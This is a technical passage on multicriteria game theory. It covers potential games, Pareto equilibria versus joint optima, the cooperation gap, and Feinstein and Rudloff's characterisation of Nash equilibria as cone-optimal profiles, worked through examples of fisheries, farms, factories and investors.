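Efficient equilibria can exist if countries care about the stock and each other's catches. Suppose the stock x grows at the rate x(1 − b ln x) without fishing, and country i's payoff at each moment is ln x + ln cᵢ + θᵢ ln cⱼ, where cᵢ is its own catch and cⱼ the other's. Both discount the future at the rate ρ. In equilibrium, country i catches a fraction (b + ρ)/(2 + θᵢ) of the stock per unit of time. The conditions of Martín-Herrán and Rincón-Zapatero imply that this equilibrium is efficient if θ₁(1 + θ₂) = 2 or θ₂(1 + θ₁) = 2.

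If θ₁ = θ₂ = 1, the two countries have the same payoff. If θ₁ = 2 and θ₂ = 0, country 2 gives no weight to country 1's catch but happens to fish exactly as much as country 1 would like. If both values are 1/2, neither equation holds, and the countries could both gain if they both fished less.

Martín-Herrán and Rincón-Zapatero model two connected fishing grounds. They find no efficient equilibrium when the fish populations follow the usual logistic growth curve, but some exist when growth is linear. Like Rincón-Zapatero and colleagues, they describe efficient equilibria as very rare.

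*A note on differential games with Pareto-optimal NASH equilibria* (Fonseca-Morales and Hernández–Lerma, 2017) identifies several more classes of efficient games, with and without randomness. These games have a potential, and their players commit to schedules in advance.

For dynamic games with several criteria, we can choose positive weights and apply any of these tests to the weighted game. By the weighting argument, an equilibrium that passes is also a joint Pareto optimum of the original game, but we would have to test one that fails against the full lists of criteria.

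### What each class guarantees

| Class | Joint optima among the equilibria, with one payoff number each | With several criteria each |
|---|---|---|
| No player affects another | All, and every joint optimum is an equilibrium | The same |
| Influence runs in one direction | All, if no player has ties | The same |
| All players share a payoff | The best profile; all equilibria if the payoff is concave and differentiable | Every joint optimum is an equilibrium, but bad equilibria can exist even with concave payoffs |
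| Strictly opposed interests | All, but so is every other profile | The same, if the players are opposed in every criterion |
| Influence only through payoffs | All, given coherence, subcoherence and continuity | All, if each player influences others only through his weighted total; otherwise no guarantee |
| Strong equilibrium | All strong equilibria, but there may be none | The same |
| Games over time | Those that pass the tests of Varaiya or of Rincón-Zapatero and colleagues | Those that pass in a weighted game with positive weights, and possibly others |

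## Games with a potential for each criterion

When all players share one payoff, we can find an equilibrium by maximising a single function. The same shortcut works in some games where the players' payoffs differ. Take the duopoly with costless production, in which firm i earns xᵢ(12 − x₁ − x₂), and consider the function

P(x) = 12(x₁ + x₂) − x₁² − x₂² − x₁x₂.

If only one firm changes its output, P changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. P is highest when both firms produce 4, so neither can gain by changing its output alone, and this is the Nash equilibrium. But P does not measure how well the firms are doing. When both cut their output to 3, P falls from 48 to 45, although both firms earn more.

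We call a function like P a potential. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced games with potentials in 1996, for players with one payoff each. If the players have several criteria, we need a potential for each criterion.

A weighted potential for criterion k is a function Pₖ of the whole profile, together with a positive scale factor cᵢₖ for each player i. Whenever player i alone changes his strategy, from xᵢ to yᵢ, it must satisfy

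uᵢₖ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢₖ(x) = cᵢₖ [Pₖ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − Pₖ(x)].

The scale factors convert changes in the potential into the player's units and are not the weights of a weighted game. The definition pairs up the players' criteria, so every player needs the same number of them.

In the factory game, p + q is a potential for profit and −(p + q) is a potential for air quality, with all scale factors equal to 1. The neighbour's smoke doesn't appear in either potential because it stays the same when only one factory changes its strategy.

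Not every criterion has a potential. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At every profile the loser gains by turning over his coin, so the players can move through all four profiles and return to the start, with the player who moves gaining at each step. A potential would have to increase at every step and still return to its starting value, which is impossible, so the game has no potential.

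### Optimising all the potentials together

Suppose each criterion has a potential, and let P₁, …, Pₘ be these potentials. I call a feasible profile a potential optimum if no other feasible profile dominates it with respect to the vector (P₁, …, Pₘ). Finding these profiles is a vector optimisation problem without players.

Every potential optimum is a Pareto equilibrium. Suppose x is a potential optimum and player i could move alone to yᵢ, raising at least one of his criteria and lowering none. Dividing each change by the positive number cᵢₖ gives the change in the corresponding potential. The move would therefore raise at least one potential and lower none, contradicting the assumption that x is a potential optimum.

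The proof doesn't require concavity or mixed strategies, so a finite game with a potential for each criterion has a Pareto equilibrium in pure strategies. The players can find one by trial and error. Each time a player switches to a strategy with a dominating list of payoffs, the sum of the potentials rises, so the players never return to an earlier profile and must eventually stop.

The converse fails because a potential optimum must rule out improvements by joint moves as well as individual ones. Ismaili proves that the Pareto equilibria are exactly the profiles whose list of potentials no single player's move can improve on. In the depot game of the two councils, the shared criteria serve as the potentials, so the potential optima are the joint optima, but every site is an equilibrium.

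### Early work

*Potential games and interactive decisions with multiple criteria* (Voorneveld, 1999) is a thesis that covers potential games in one part and players with several objectives in the other. *Existence of approximate Pareto equilibria in multicriteria games* (Pusillo and Patrone, 2004) combines the two subjects.

Patrone, Pusillo and Tijs (2007), in *Multicriteria games and potentials*, work mostly with two criteria and scale factors of 1. They show that such a game always splits into two simpler ones. In the first, all players receive the list of potentials. In the second, no player's own strategy affects his own payoffs. This is their example, with player 1 choosing the row:

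| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 gets (0, 3), 2 gets (0, 5) | 1 gets (4, 5), 2 gets (1, 3) |
| **Bottom** | 1 gets (0, 0), 2 gets (1, 3) | 1 gets (5, 5), 2 gets (3, 4) |

The potentials are (0, 3) at Top–Left, (1, 1) at Top–Right, (0, 0) at Bottom–Left and (2, 1) at Bottom–Right. Subtracting them from player 1's payoffs leaves a remainder of (0, 0) if player 2 chooses Left and (3, 4) if player 2 chooses Right, which player 1 cannot affect. Player 2's remainder is (0, 2) if player 1 chooses Top and (1, 3) if player 1 chooses Bottom.

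Top–Left and Bottom–Right are the potential optima. They are also the only Pareto equilibria and the only joint optima among the pure profiles. Which profiles are jointly optimal depends on the remainders. If we subtract 2 from player 2's second criterion whenever player 1 chooses Top, the potentials and the equilibria stay the same. But the players get (0, 3) and (0, 3) at Top–Left, and Bottom–Right is better for both in every criterion.

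Patrone and colleagues maximise P₁ + P₂ to prove that every finite game of this kind has a pure Pareto equilibrium. If the strategy sets are infinite, the sum may have no maximum, as when each player chooses a number strictly between 0 and 1 and wants it to be as large as possible. But if the potentials are bounded above, any profile that brings the sum within ε of its least upper bound is an approximate equilibrium. In such a profile, no player can gain more than ε in one criterion by deviating alone without losing in another.

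A two-player zero-sum game has potentials with scale factors of 1 only if player 1's payoff list has the form f(x₁) − g(x₂), so that each player's choice adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the other does. Few zero-sum games meet this condition. Shapley's combat problem would meet it only if each blocking move caused the same delay and losses against every advance.

In *Classes of multiojectives games possessing Pareto equilibria*, Levaggi and Pusillo (2017) extended the theory to weighted potentials and applied it to water resources, voluntary contributions and agreements between telecommunication networks.

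### Shared and private terms

Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso (2025), in *Cooperative vs Noncooperative Scenarios in Multi-Objective Potential games*, ask how potential optima relate to both Pareto equilibria and joint optima. Their players minimise costs, so the signs here are the reverse of theirs. They assume that each payoff has the form

uᵢₖ(x) = cᵢₖ φₖ(x) + gᵢₖ(xᵢ).

The shared term φₖ depends on everybody's strategy and is the same for all players up to the scale factor. The private term gᵢₖ depends only on player i's own strategy. The potential for criterion k is then

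Pₖ(x) = φₖ(x) + Σᵢ gᵢₖ(xᵢ)/cᵢₖ,

because when player i moves alone, every other player's private term stays fixed. Lampariello and colleagues also assume that the strategy sets are convex, closed and bounded, and that the terms are differentiable and concave in each player's own strategy.

Their first theorem connects weights on the potentials to weights on the players' criteria. Suppose x maximises π₁P₁ + … + πₘPₘ for some positive weights πₖ. Then x is a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game in which player i gives criterion k the weight

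τᵢₖ = πₖ/cᵢₖ.

If player i alone deviates from x, his weighted payoff changes by Σₖ τᵢₖcᵢₖ ΔPₖ = Σₖ πₖ ΔPₖ, where ΔPₖ is the change in the k-th potential. This sum cannot be positive, because x maximises the weighted sum of the potentials.

The potential method can miss equilibria because the scale factors tie the players' weights together. With n players and m criteria, it has only m − 1 free weights, while the method of weights has n(m − 1). If all the scale factors are 1, the potential method finds only equilibria that arise when all players weigh the criteria in the same way.

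### Equilibria that the potentials miss

Lampariello and colleagues give an example with two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1. Let d = 1 + x₂ − x₁. Player i receives the list

(−xᵢ − d²/4, xᵢ − d²/4).

Both players lose d²/4 in both criteria. This loss is zero at (1, 0) and reaches its maximum of 1 at (0, 1). The potentials are −(x₁ + x₂) − d²/4 and (x₁ + x₂) − d²/4.

When a player raises his own number, his first criterion falls and his second rises, so every profile in the square is a Pareto equilibrium. Only the profiles with x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0, two sides of the square, are potential optima. At any other profile, the players can raise x₁ and lower x₂ by the same small amount. This keeps their sum the same and reduces the shared loss, so both potentials rise.

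The profile (0, 1) is a Pareto equilibrium that we cannot find by optimising the potentials. With x₂ = 1, player 1's first criterion equals −1 − x₁²/4, which is highest at x₁ = 0. With x₁ = 0, player 2's second criterion equals −(1 − x₂)²/4, which is highest at x₂ = 1. So a player who changes his number does worse on that criterion. But both potentials are higher at (1/2, 1/2), where they equal (−1.25, 0.75), than at (0, 1), where they equal (−2, 0).

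The missing equilibria are those in which the players weight the criteria differently. For an interior profile to be an equilibrium of a weighted game, player 1 must put weight 1/2 + d/4 on the first criterion and player 2 must put weight 1/2 − d/4 on it. These weights always differ, because d is positive at every interior profile. At (0, 1) they become 1 and 0, so no positive weights support that equilibrium.

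Some of the equilibria that the potentials miss are worse for both players in every criterion than another profile, as (0, 1) is compared with (1/2, 1/2). Others, such as (0.8, 0.4), are joint optima. A joint move helps a player in both criteria only if the shared loss falls by more than his own number changes. If both players move a distance t towards (1, 0), the shared loss falls by t(d − t), which exceeds t only if d is above 1 + t. Unequal moves do no better, so the joint optima are the profiles with d at most 1, which are those with x₂ ≤ x₁.

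### When the potentials find the other equilibria

The second theorem of Lampariello and colleagues covers games in which other players affect only one of each player's criteria, and this shared term is jointly concave in all players' strategies. Every Pareto equilibrium supported by positive weights is then an optimum of the potential, if we choose the scale factors of the other, private criteria to suit that equilibrium.

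If each player's payoff in criterion k depends only on that player's own strategy, so that uᵢₖ(x) = gᵢₖ(xᵢ), then Σᵢ gᵢₖ(xᵢ)/cᵢₖ is a potential for that criterion for any positive scale factors cᵢₖ.

The proof takes an equilibrium with weights τᵢₖ and divides each player's weighted payoff by his weight and scale factor for the shared criterion. Each player's payoff is then the same shared term plus his own private terms. Adding all players' private terms to the shared term gives a concave function that no player can raise by changing only his own strategy. The equilibrium therefore maximises this function, as it would if the players shared a concave, differentiable payoff. With scale factors cᵢₖ = τᵢ₁cᵢ₁/τᵢₖ for the private criteria, the function is the sum of the potentials.

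Suppose two farms draw amounts x₁ and x₂ from a lake, each between 0 and 1. Both suffer the damage (x₁ + x₂)²/2 to the lake, and farm i also suffers a shortfall of (1 − xᵢ)²/2 in its own harvest. A farm that draws more increases the damage and reduces its shortfall, so every profile is a Pareto equilibrium.

If we give the two shortfalls equal scale factors, the only potential optima are the profiles with x₁ = x₂, because equal amounts give the smallest total shortfall for any given damage. The equilibrium (0.2, 0.4) is a potential optimum only with unequal scale factors. There, farm 1 weighs its shortfall 0.75 times as heavily as the damage, and farm 2 weighs its shortfall and the damage equally, so scale factors of 4/3 and 1 make the equilibrium a potential optimum.

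To find all these equilibria, we have to vary both the scale factors and the weights on the potentials, so there are as many free parameters as in the method of weights. But each calculation is easier, because we maximise one concave function instead of solving a game.

Lampariello and colleagues describe the theorem as a way to compute the full set of Pareto equilibria in this class, but it assumes positive weights. At (1, 0.5), farm 1 has no shortfall and farm 2 faces a trade-off, so this is a Pareto equilibrium. No scale factors make it a potential optimum, because if farm 1 draws slightly less and farm 2 raises its amount by half as much, the damage falls and farm 2's first-order improvement outweighs farm 1's second-order shortfall.

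### When potential optima are joint optima

Potential optima are also joint optima if each criterion is either purely shared or purely private. Suppose a profile y dominated a potential optimum x in the full list of payoffs. Then no shared or private term would be lower at y, and at least one would be higher. Each potential is either a shared term or a positively weighted sum of private terms, so y would also dominate x in the potentials, contradicting the optimality of x.

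By the third theorem, a profile maximises a positively weighted sum of the potentials exactly when it maximises a certain positively weighted sum of all the players' criteria. Each player's weights on the shared criteria are the same as in the equilibrium, but the weights on the private criteria are larger, by a factor of n if n players count equally in the sum.

Lampariello and colleagues call this discrepancy the cooperation gap. Suppose both farms weigh their shortfall twice as heavily as the damage, so that each draws 1/2 in equilibrium. These draws are jointly optimal across the full list of criteria, since any change would worsen the damage or somebody's shortfall. But they would maximise the farms' combined weighted payoffs only if both farms weighed their shortfall four times as heavily as the damage. With their actual weights, the best joint choice is for each to draw 1/3, which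 cuts each farm's weighted loss from 0.75 to about 0.67.

The factor of two arises because a farm acting alone counts only its own share of the damage from its water use, while farms planning jointly count the damage to both. The players therefore have different preferences under the two readings of the same profile. If we know only that the profile is undominated in the full list, we can't tell whether the players would gain from an agreement.

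The gap closes if every criterion is purely shared, as in the fourth theorem. The weights τᵢₖ = πₖ/cᵢₖ then give every player the same weighted payoff, π₁φ₁ + … + πₘφₘ. A profile that maximises this payoff is both an equilibrium and a joint optimum under the same preferences, however much each player counts in the joint total. Other equilibria may still be worse, as in the depot example.

Lampariello and colleagues suggest bringing any game with potentials into this class by replacing player i's payoff in criterion k with cᵢₖPₖ, so that the players knowingly pursue the potentials. The Pareto equilibria stay the same, and the joint optima of the new game are exactly the potential optima. These can differ considerably from the joint optima of the original game, because the payoffs are different. In the example with the shared loss d²/4, the joint optima shrink from a triangle to two of its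 sides.

#### Picking one potential optimum

The potentials usually have many optima. In a follow-up paper, *Multi-Objective Potential Games via Hypervolume Maximization*, Lampariello, Sagratella and Sasso (2026) choose one by maximising the product of the gains in the potentials over a reference profile. They borrow the idea from bargaining theory. If we start from (0, 1) in their example, where the potentials are (−2, 0), the method selects (1, 0), where the potentials are (−1, 1).

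The gains in the players' own criteria are different. Player 1 goes from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1) and player 2 from (−2, 0) to (0, 0), so each gains 2 in one criterion and nothing in the other. Each player's choice maximises a product of gains measured from a distorted starting point, which here is the other player's starting list. The distortion comes from changes in the other players' private terms, so it disappears when all criteria are purely shared.

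### Investors who share trading costs

The 2025 paper applies these results to several investors who each divide a budget among the same assets. Each investor wants to keep four quantities small:

- *Expected loss* is minus the return that the investor expects from his portfolio. It is private, because it uses his own forecasts.
- *Return variance* measures risk and is also private.
- *Transaction cost* is shared. It grows with the square of the investors' combined purchases, and they split the total in proportion to their budgets.
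- *Sustainability cost* is minus the bonus that the firm pays for holding assets with good environmental and social scores. The investors split the total bonus in the same way, so this quantity is shared too.

Lampariello and colleagues combine these quantities into two criteria in four ways, sometimes turning a quantity into a limit that the investor must respect.

| Model | First criterion | Second criterion | Limits on | What holds for potential optima |
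|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Transaction cost + expected loss | Sustainability cost | Variance | They are Pareto equilibria |
| II | Transaction cost + sustainability cost + expected loss | Variance | Nothing | They also include every equilibrium that positive weights support, given suitable scale factors |
| III | Expected loss | Transaction cost + sustainability cost | Variance | As in II, and they are joint optima, but with a cooperation gap |
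| IV | Transaction cost | Sustainability cost | Expected loss and variance | They are equilibria and joint optima under the same preferences |

Model III has the same structure as the lake game, with trading costs in place of the damage. In Model I, one criterion is shared and the other combines a shared term with a private one, so the model satisfies only the conditions of the first theorem.

They also show that an equilibrium of any of the four models remains a Pareto equilibrium when each investor treats all four quantities as separate criteria. Suppose an investor could move alone to a portfolio that is at least as good in all four. That portfolio would satisfy the same limits at no higher weighted cost. If transaction costs have positive weight, the investor's best portfolio is unique, because these costs are strictly convex in the investor's own purchases. The two portfolios must therefore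 be the same.

The result concerns individual moves, and joint optimality doesn't carry over in the same way. Suppose that in model IV two investors with equal budgets each hold the asset for which the other has the higher forecast, and that both consider the two assets equally risky. If they swapped portfolios, both would expect a higher return, while the combined purchases, and therefore the costs and bonuses, would stay the same. The original profile can still be a joint optimum because model IV treats expected loss only as a limit. Model IV's guarantee is therefore strong partly because its criteria include so little.

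### What the potentials leave out

In the factory example, many potential optima are not joint optima. At s = 2, the potentials are p + q and −(p + q), so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. Every profile is therefore a potential optimum, but only those with p = 0 or q = 0 are joint optima. If we weight the potentials equally, as in the existence proof of Patrone and colleagues, their sum is zero everywhere, so a solver may return "both dirty" even though "both clean" dominates it.

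If the smoke blows away from the factory that makes it, no factory affects its own air, so the potential for air is constant. The potential for profit is still p + q. "Both dirty" is now the only potential optimum, and "both clean" still dominates it.

The factory game has the form that Lampariello and colleagues assume. For example, at s = 2 we can write A's profit as a shared term −2(p + q) plus a private term 3 + 3p. But each criterion then mixes the two kinds of term, so the third theorem does not apply. We could have seen this beforehand by checking whether every criterion is purely shared or purely private.

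The potentials do not depend on the harm s, because s changes only the part of a factory's payoffs that the factory cannot influence. But s does determine which profiles are joint optima. Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, call this part of the payoffs the nonstrategic part of a game and study it for players with one payoff each. They show that changing it does not change the equilibria but can change whether they are efficient. For any finite game with a pure Nash equilibrium, we can choose the nonstrategic part so that the pure equilibria are exactly the Pareto optimal pure profiles.

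The construction first shifts the payoffs so that every player gets zero at every pure equilibrium. It then subtracts a large enough amount from a player's payoff whenever the others' strategies are not part of any equilibrium. No player can influence his own deduction, so incentives don't change. At every pure profile that is not an equilibrium, at least one player now gets less than zero and nobody gets more than zero.

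## Rewriting any game so that its equilibria are Pareto optima

Candogan and colleagues make a game's equilibria Pareto optimal by changing the players' payoffs, and their construction needs a game with a pure equilibrium. Feinstein and Rudloff keep the payoffs but change how profiles are compared. For any game, they construct a vector optimisation problem whose solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. Their paper was a 2021 preprint and appeared in *Operations Research* in 2024. They use costs, and I reverse the signs so that players maximise as before.

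### Why the joint problem gives the wrong profiles

The obvious thing to try is the joint problem, whose solutions are the joint Pareto optima. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both choose C and 1 if both choose N. If only one player chooses N, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. The joint Pareto optima are then the three profiles other than the equilibrium (N, N).

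The joint problem can also return far too many profiles. In the game of odds and evens, two players say zero or one at the same moment. If the sum is even, player 2 pays player 1 one unit, and if it is odd, player 1 pays player 2. Let x₁ and x₂ be the probabilities with which they say one. Player 1's expected payoff is then

u₁ = (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂),

and player 2's is −u₁. The game is zero-sum, so every pair of probabilities is a joint Pareto optimum, but only (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium.

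Ranking the payoff lists in some other way would not identify the equilibria either. Suppose we change the prisoner's dilemma so that a player who chooses C alone gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The four payoff lists are the same as before, but mutual C is now the only equilibrium. Any rule that depends only on the payoff lists gives the same answer for both games, so it is wrong for at least one of them. A correct rule must also take into account which players have to change strategy to get from one list to another.

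### Adding the strategies and restricting the comparison

Feinstein and Rudloff therefore put the strategies into the objective. Each profile x now has the list

(x, u(x)) = (x₁, …, x_N, u₁(x), …, u_N(x)),

which has four entries in odds and evens.

They then choose an ordering cone under which two profiles are comparable only if at most one player's strategy differs between them. Let d be the change in the strategies and e the change in the payoffs. The cone C contains the difference (d, e) if there is some player i for whom

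d₋ᵢ = 0 and eᵢ ≥ 0.

A profile y is thus at least as good as x when, for some player i, every other player plays the same strategy in both profiles and player i's payoff is no lower at y. If two or more players' strategies differ, neither profile is at least as good as the other. If exactly one player's strategy differs, the comparison depends only on that player's payoff.

The cone C is the union of smaller cones C₁, …, C_N, one for each player. With two players who each choose a number, the smaller cones allow these changes:

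| Cone | Change in x₁ | Change in x₂ | Change in u₁ | Change in u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C₁** | any | zero | zero or more | any |
| **C₂** | zero | any | any | zero or more |

A profile y beats a profile x if y is at least as good as x and x is not at least as good as y. A feasible profile is cone-optimal if no feasible profile beats it. If C were the ordinary Pareto comparison, this would be the usual definition of an undominated point.

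### The theorem and its proof

Feinstein and Rudloff prove that a feasible profile is a Nash equilibrium exactly when it is cone-optimal. The theorem holds for any number of players, any strategy sets and any payoffs, including when the players share a constraint.

To prove it, suppose y beats x. Then y is at least as good as x, so there is a player i such that everyone else plays the same in both profiles and uᵢ(y) ≥ uᵢ(x). A profile does not beat itself, so x and y must differ in player i's strategy. Since only player i's strategy differs, x would be at least as good as y only if uᵢ(x) ≥ uᵢ(y). But y beats x, so x is not at least as good as y, and uᵢ(y) > uᵢ(x). Player i therefore gains by moving alone from x to y.

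Conversely, if some player gains by moving alone from x to y, then y beats x. The cone-optimal profiles are therefore those from which no player gains by moving alone, and these are the Nash equilibria.

Feinstein and Rudloff give a slightly longer argument, using a lemma that is useful for computation. By this lemma, a profile is cone-optimal under C exactly when it is optimal under each of the cones C₁, …, C_N separately.

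- Suppose y beats x under Cᵢ. Then only player i's strategy differs, and player i gains. Another player's cone could reverse the comparison only if player i's strategy were the same in both profiles, which it is not. So y beats x under C as well.
- Suppose y beats x under C. Then y is at least as good as x under some Cᵢ, and x is not at least as good as y under any of the cones. So y beats x under Cᵢ.

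The first half could fail for an arbitrary union of cones, because one cone might cancel a comparison from another. Including the strategies in the objective prevents this.

### Why the comparison cannot be transitive

Unlike an ordinary Pareto comparison, comparison using the cone C is not transitive, so z can be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as x, without z being at least as good as x. In the prisoner's dilemma, if player 1 switches from strategy C to N while player 2 keeps playing C, the new profile beats mutual C because player 1's payoff rises from 2 to 3. If player 2 then also switches to N, mutual N beats that profile because player 2's payoff rises from 0 to 1. But mutual N and mutual C are not comparable, because both players' strategies differ.

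The comparison can be cyclic. Without randomising, odds and evens is matching pennies, in which four moves, each a gain for the player who makes it, lead back to the start. Each of the four profiles beats the one before it, so none is cone-optimal. This agrees with the game having no pure equilibrium.

In a finite game, a transitive comparison always leaves at least one profile unbeaten. If we start anywhere and keep moving to a profile that beats the current one, transitivity prevents us from returning to an earlier profile, so we must eventually stop at one that nothing beats. But some finite games have no pure Nash equilibrium, so a comparison whose unbeaten profiles are the Nash equilibria of every finite game must allow cycles. A convex cone always gives a transitive comparison, so the cone C must be non-convex.

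### One convex cone for each player

Each of the smaller cones Cᵢ is convex. Under Cᵢ, profiles are comparable only if they have the same strategies for the other players, and among those, the ones with the highest uᵢ are best. The optimal profiles under Cᵢ are therefore those in which player i's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. These profiles form the graph of player i's best responses. By the lemma, the Nash equilibria are the profiles that lie on every player's graph.

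We can also do without special cones. Feinstein, Hey and Rudloff (2023), in *Approximating the set of Nash equilibria for convex games*, give the problem for player i in a plain form:

maximise (x₋ᵢ, −x₋ᵢ, uᵢ(x)) under the ordinary Pareto comparison.

Each number in the other players' strategies appears twice, once with each sign. If one copy rises, the other falls, so one profile can dominate another only if these numbers are the same in both. The profile with the better payoff then dominates, as under Cᵢ. The Nash equilibria are the profiles that solve this problem for every player.

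If each of three opponents chooses one number, player i's problem has seven criteria. Feinstein and colleagues reduce them to five by replacing the negatives of those numbers with a single criterion, minus the sum of the three numbers. If no number falls and their sum does not rise, no number has changed, so the solutions are the same.

The plain form also works with approximate equilibria. A profile is ε-optimal for player i if no feasible profile with the same strategies for the other players raises player i's payoff by more than ε. Feinstein and colleagues prove that the ε-approximate equilibria are exactly the profiles that are ε-optimal for every player. The tolerance has to apply only to the payoff. If it also applied to the copies of x₋ᵢ, we would be comparing player i's replies to slightly different strategies of the other players.

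### Odds and evens, and a variant

In odds and evens, player 1 maximises (x₂, −x₂, (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂)). For each value of x₂, we look for the best x₁:

- If x₂ is below 1/2, the second factor is positive, so the best choice is x₁ = 0.
- If x₂ is above 1/2, the second factor is negative, so the best choice is x₁ = 1.
- If x₂ = 1/2, the payoff is zero for every x₁, so all choices are optimal.

Player 1's solutions therefore form a path of three line segments, from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2), across to (1, 1/2) and up to (1, 1). Player 2 wants the numbers to differ, so the same reasoning gives a path from (0, 1) to (1/2, 1), down to (1/2, 0) and across to (1, 0). The two paths meet only at the equilibrium, (1/2, 1/2).

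The cones are convex, but neither player's payoff is concave in both probabilities together, so these are not convex optimisation problems. The theorem still holds, and this game is small enough that we can solve the problems by hand.

Feinstein and Rudloff then change player 2's payoff to −|x₁ − x₂|, so that player 2 wants to copy player 1's probability. Player 1's path stays the same, and player 2's solutions are now the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The diagonal meets the path at (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 1), so the game has three equilibria.

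All three are cone-optimal, but the only joint Pareto optima are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Player 1 gets 1 at those two points and 0 at (1/2, 1/2), while player 2 gets 0 at all three, so (0, 0) dominates (1/2, 1/2) in the ordinary sense. The cone C does not rank (0, 0) above (1/2, 1/2), because both players would have to change strategy to get from one to the other.

Feinstein and Rudloff suggest that we can now think of Nash equilibria as a special type of Pareto efficiency. This is right as a statement about vector optimisation but not about welfare, because all the players may prefer to leave a cone-optimal profile together, as they would with mutual N in the prisoner's dilemma.

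### Games with payoff lists

When each player has several criteria, we replace the condition eᵢ ≥ 0 in the definition of the cone C with the condition that no entry of player i's list falls. One profile then beats another exactly when one player moves alone and reaches a dominating list, so the cone-optimal profiles are the Pareto equilibria. If player i compares lists by an ordering cone of his own, we require eᵢ to lie in that cone. Deepan and colleagues define equilibria for games in which each player has his own cone and his available strategies may depend on the others' choices.

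In the plain form, we simply add the player's other criteria to his problem. In the version of the factory game where the smoke blows away, factory A maximises

(q, −q, 3 + p − 2q, 4 − 2q).

For a given q, only the profit depends on p, and it rises with p, so A's solutions are the profiles with p = 1. B's solutions are the profiles with q = 1, and the only profile in both sets is "both dirty". This profile is not comparable with "both clean" under the cone C, even though "both clean" dominates it.

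At s = 2, every profile solves both factories' problems, in agreement with the method of weights.

The two methods can also disagree. Take again the two firms that want both profit and sales revenue, with a cost of 3 per unit and a price of 12 − q₁ − q₂. Firm 1 maximises

(q₂, −q₂, q₁(9 − q₁ − q₂), q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂)).

For a given q₂, firm 1's profit is highest at an output of (9 − q₂)/2 and its revenue at (12 − q₂)/2. Between these outputs, producing more raises revenue but lowers profit. Below them both criteria rise with output, and above them both fall. Firm 1's solutions are therefore the band of profiles in which its output lies between the two values, inclusive. Firm 2 has a similar band.

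The two bands overlap in a parallelogram with corners (3, 3), (2, 5), (4, 4) and (5, 2), which is the full set of Pareto equilibria. Positive weights give only the interior, because on the edges some firm cares about only one of its criteria.

The theorem also covers players who cannot mix their actions, for whom weights can fail badly. In Ismaili's example of a single player with three actions, the plain form yields all three, including the one that no weights support.

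### Players with different constraints

So far, all players have faced the same constraint on the whole profile. Such a constraint can make the theorem almost trivial. For the two climbers on one rope, no two feasible profiles differ in only one climber's height, so no profile beats any other.

In a generalised game, each player i has his own set Xᵢ of permitted profiles. An equilibrium is a profile in all these sets from which no player can gain by moving alone to another profile in his own set, even one outside another player's set. Feinstein and Rudloff show that the equilibria are still the profiles that solve every player's problem, if we solve player i's problem over Xᵢ.

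In this general case there are N problems over N different sets, and Feinstein and Rudloff find no meaningful single constraint set that would merge them into one problem with the cone C. They give two bounds instead, each of which comes from a game with a shared constraint:

- In the *intersection game*, the players may use only profiles that satisfy everyone's constraints. Every equilibrium of the original game is also an equilibrium of this one, because each player has fewer moves available.
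- In the *union game*, the players may use any profile that satisfies at least one player's constraints. If an equilibrium of this game satisfies everyone's constraints, it is also an equilibrium of the original game, because each player had at least as many moves available and still found no improvement.

For example, suppose two farms draw amounts x₁ and x₂ of water, each between 0 and 1, and each wants as much as possible. Farm 1's licence requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and farm 2's requires x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1.5. Farm 1's best response is 1 − x₂ and farm 2's is (1.5 − x₁)/2, so the only equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5).

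In the intersection game, both licences bind both farms. The equilibria form a bent line from (0, 0.75) through (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). At (0.8, 0.2), for instance, farm 2's own licence would let it draw 0.35, but this would break farm 1's licence. Farm 2 therefore stays at 0.2, whereas in the original game it would draw more. Feinstein and Rudloff likewise explain the gap between the two games by noting that a generalised game leaves out profiles that are stable only because players respect one another's limits.

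In the union game, the equilibria run from (0, 1) through (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0.25). Only (0.5, 0.5) satisfies both licences, and the lower bound is exact. But the set of profiles that satisfy at least one licence is not convex, and its closed convex hull is usually easier to work with. With the hull, the equilibria form a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0.25), every point on it breaks a licence, and the lower bound is empty. The same happens in one of Feinstein and Rudloff's examples, although that game has four equilibria.

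The intersection game can be interesting in itself. Feinstein and Rudloff mention a model by Braouezec and Kiani in which nations choose how much to pollute, and each must meet its own target for industrial production. This generalised game may have no equilibrium, but a treaty that makes all the constraints binding on every nation can guarantee that one exists.

### How much the theorem adds

Feinstein and Rudloff's optimisation problem is useful because we can write it down directly from the payoffs and the constraints, without knowing any equilibria. We could present any set of profiles as the solutions of an optimisation problem by maximising a function that equals 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere, but we would need to know the set in advance to define that function.

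The theorem is still close to a familiar fact. Feinstein and Rudloff point out that their split into one problem per player restates the description of equilibria as the points where the graphs of the best responses meet. Feinstein and colleagues call the plain form of the theorem immediate. For games with differentiable payoffs that satisfy the usual convexity conditions, even the first-order conditions are the same for equilibria and for Pareto optima of the rewritten problem. Both require that no permitted small change in a player's own strategy raises his payoff to first order.

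The rewriting is mainly useful in practice, because an algorithm that finds all the undominated points of a vector optimisation problem can now find all the equilibria of a game, even when there are infinitely many, without searching for fixed points. The theorem does not require an equilibrium to exist or be unique. If none exists, the intersection of the players' solutions is empty.

The algorithm must find points that are Pareto optimal in the strict sense, but many methods accept weakly optimal points, which no other point improves on in every criterion. In the plain form, no point can improve on another in every criterion, because x₋ᵢ and −x₋ᵢ cannot both rise. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that every feasible profile is weakly optimal, so weak optimality cannot distinguish equilibria from other profiles. The same problem arises with weights. If we put equal weight on x₂ and −x₂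 and none on the payoff, the weighted total is zero at every profile.

### Earlier comparisons between profiles

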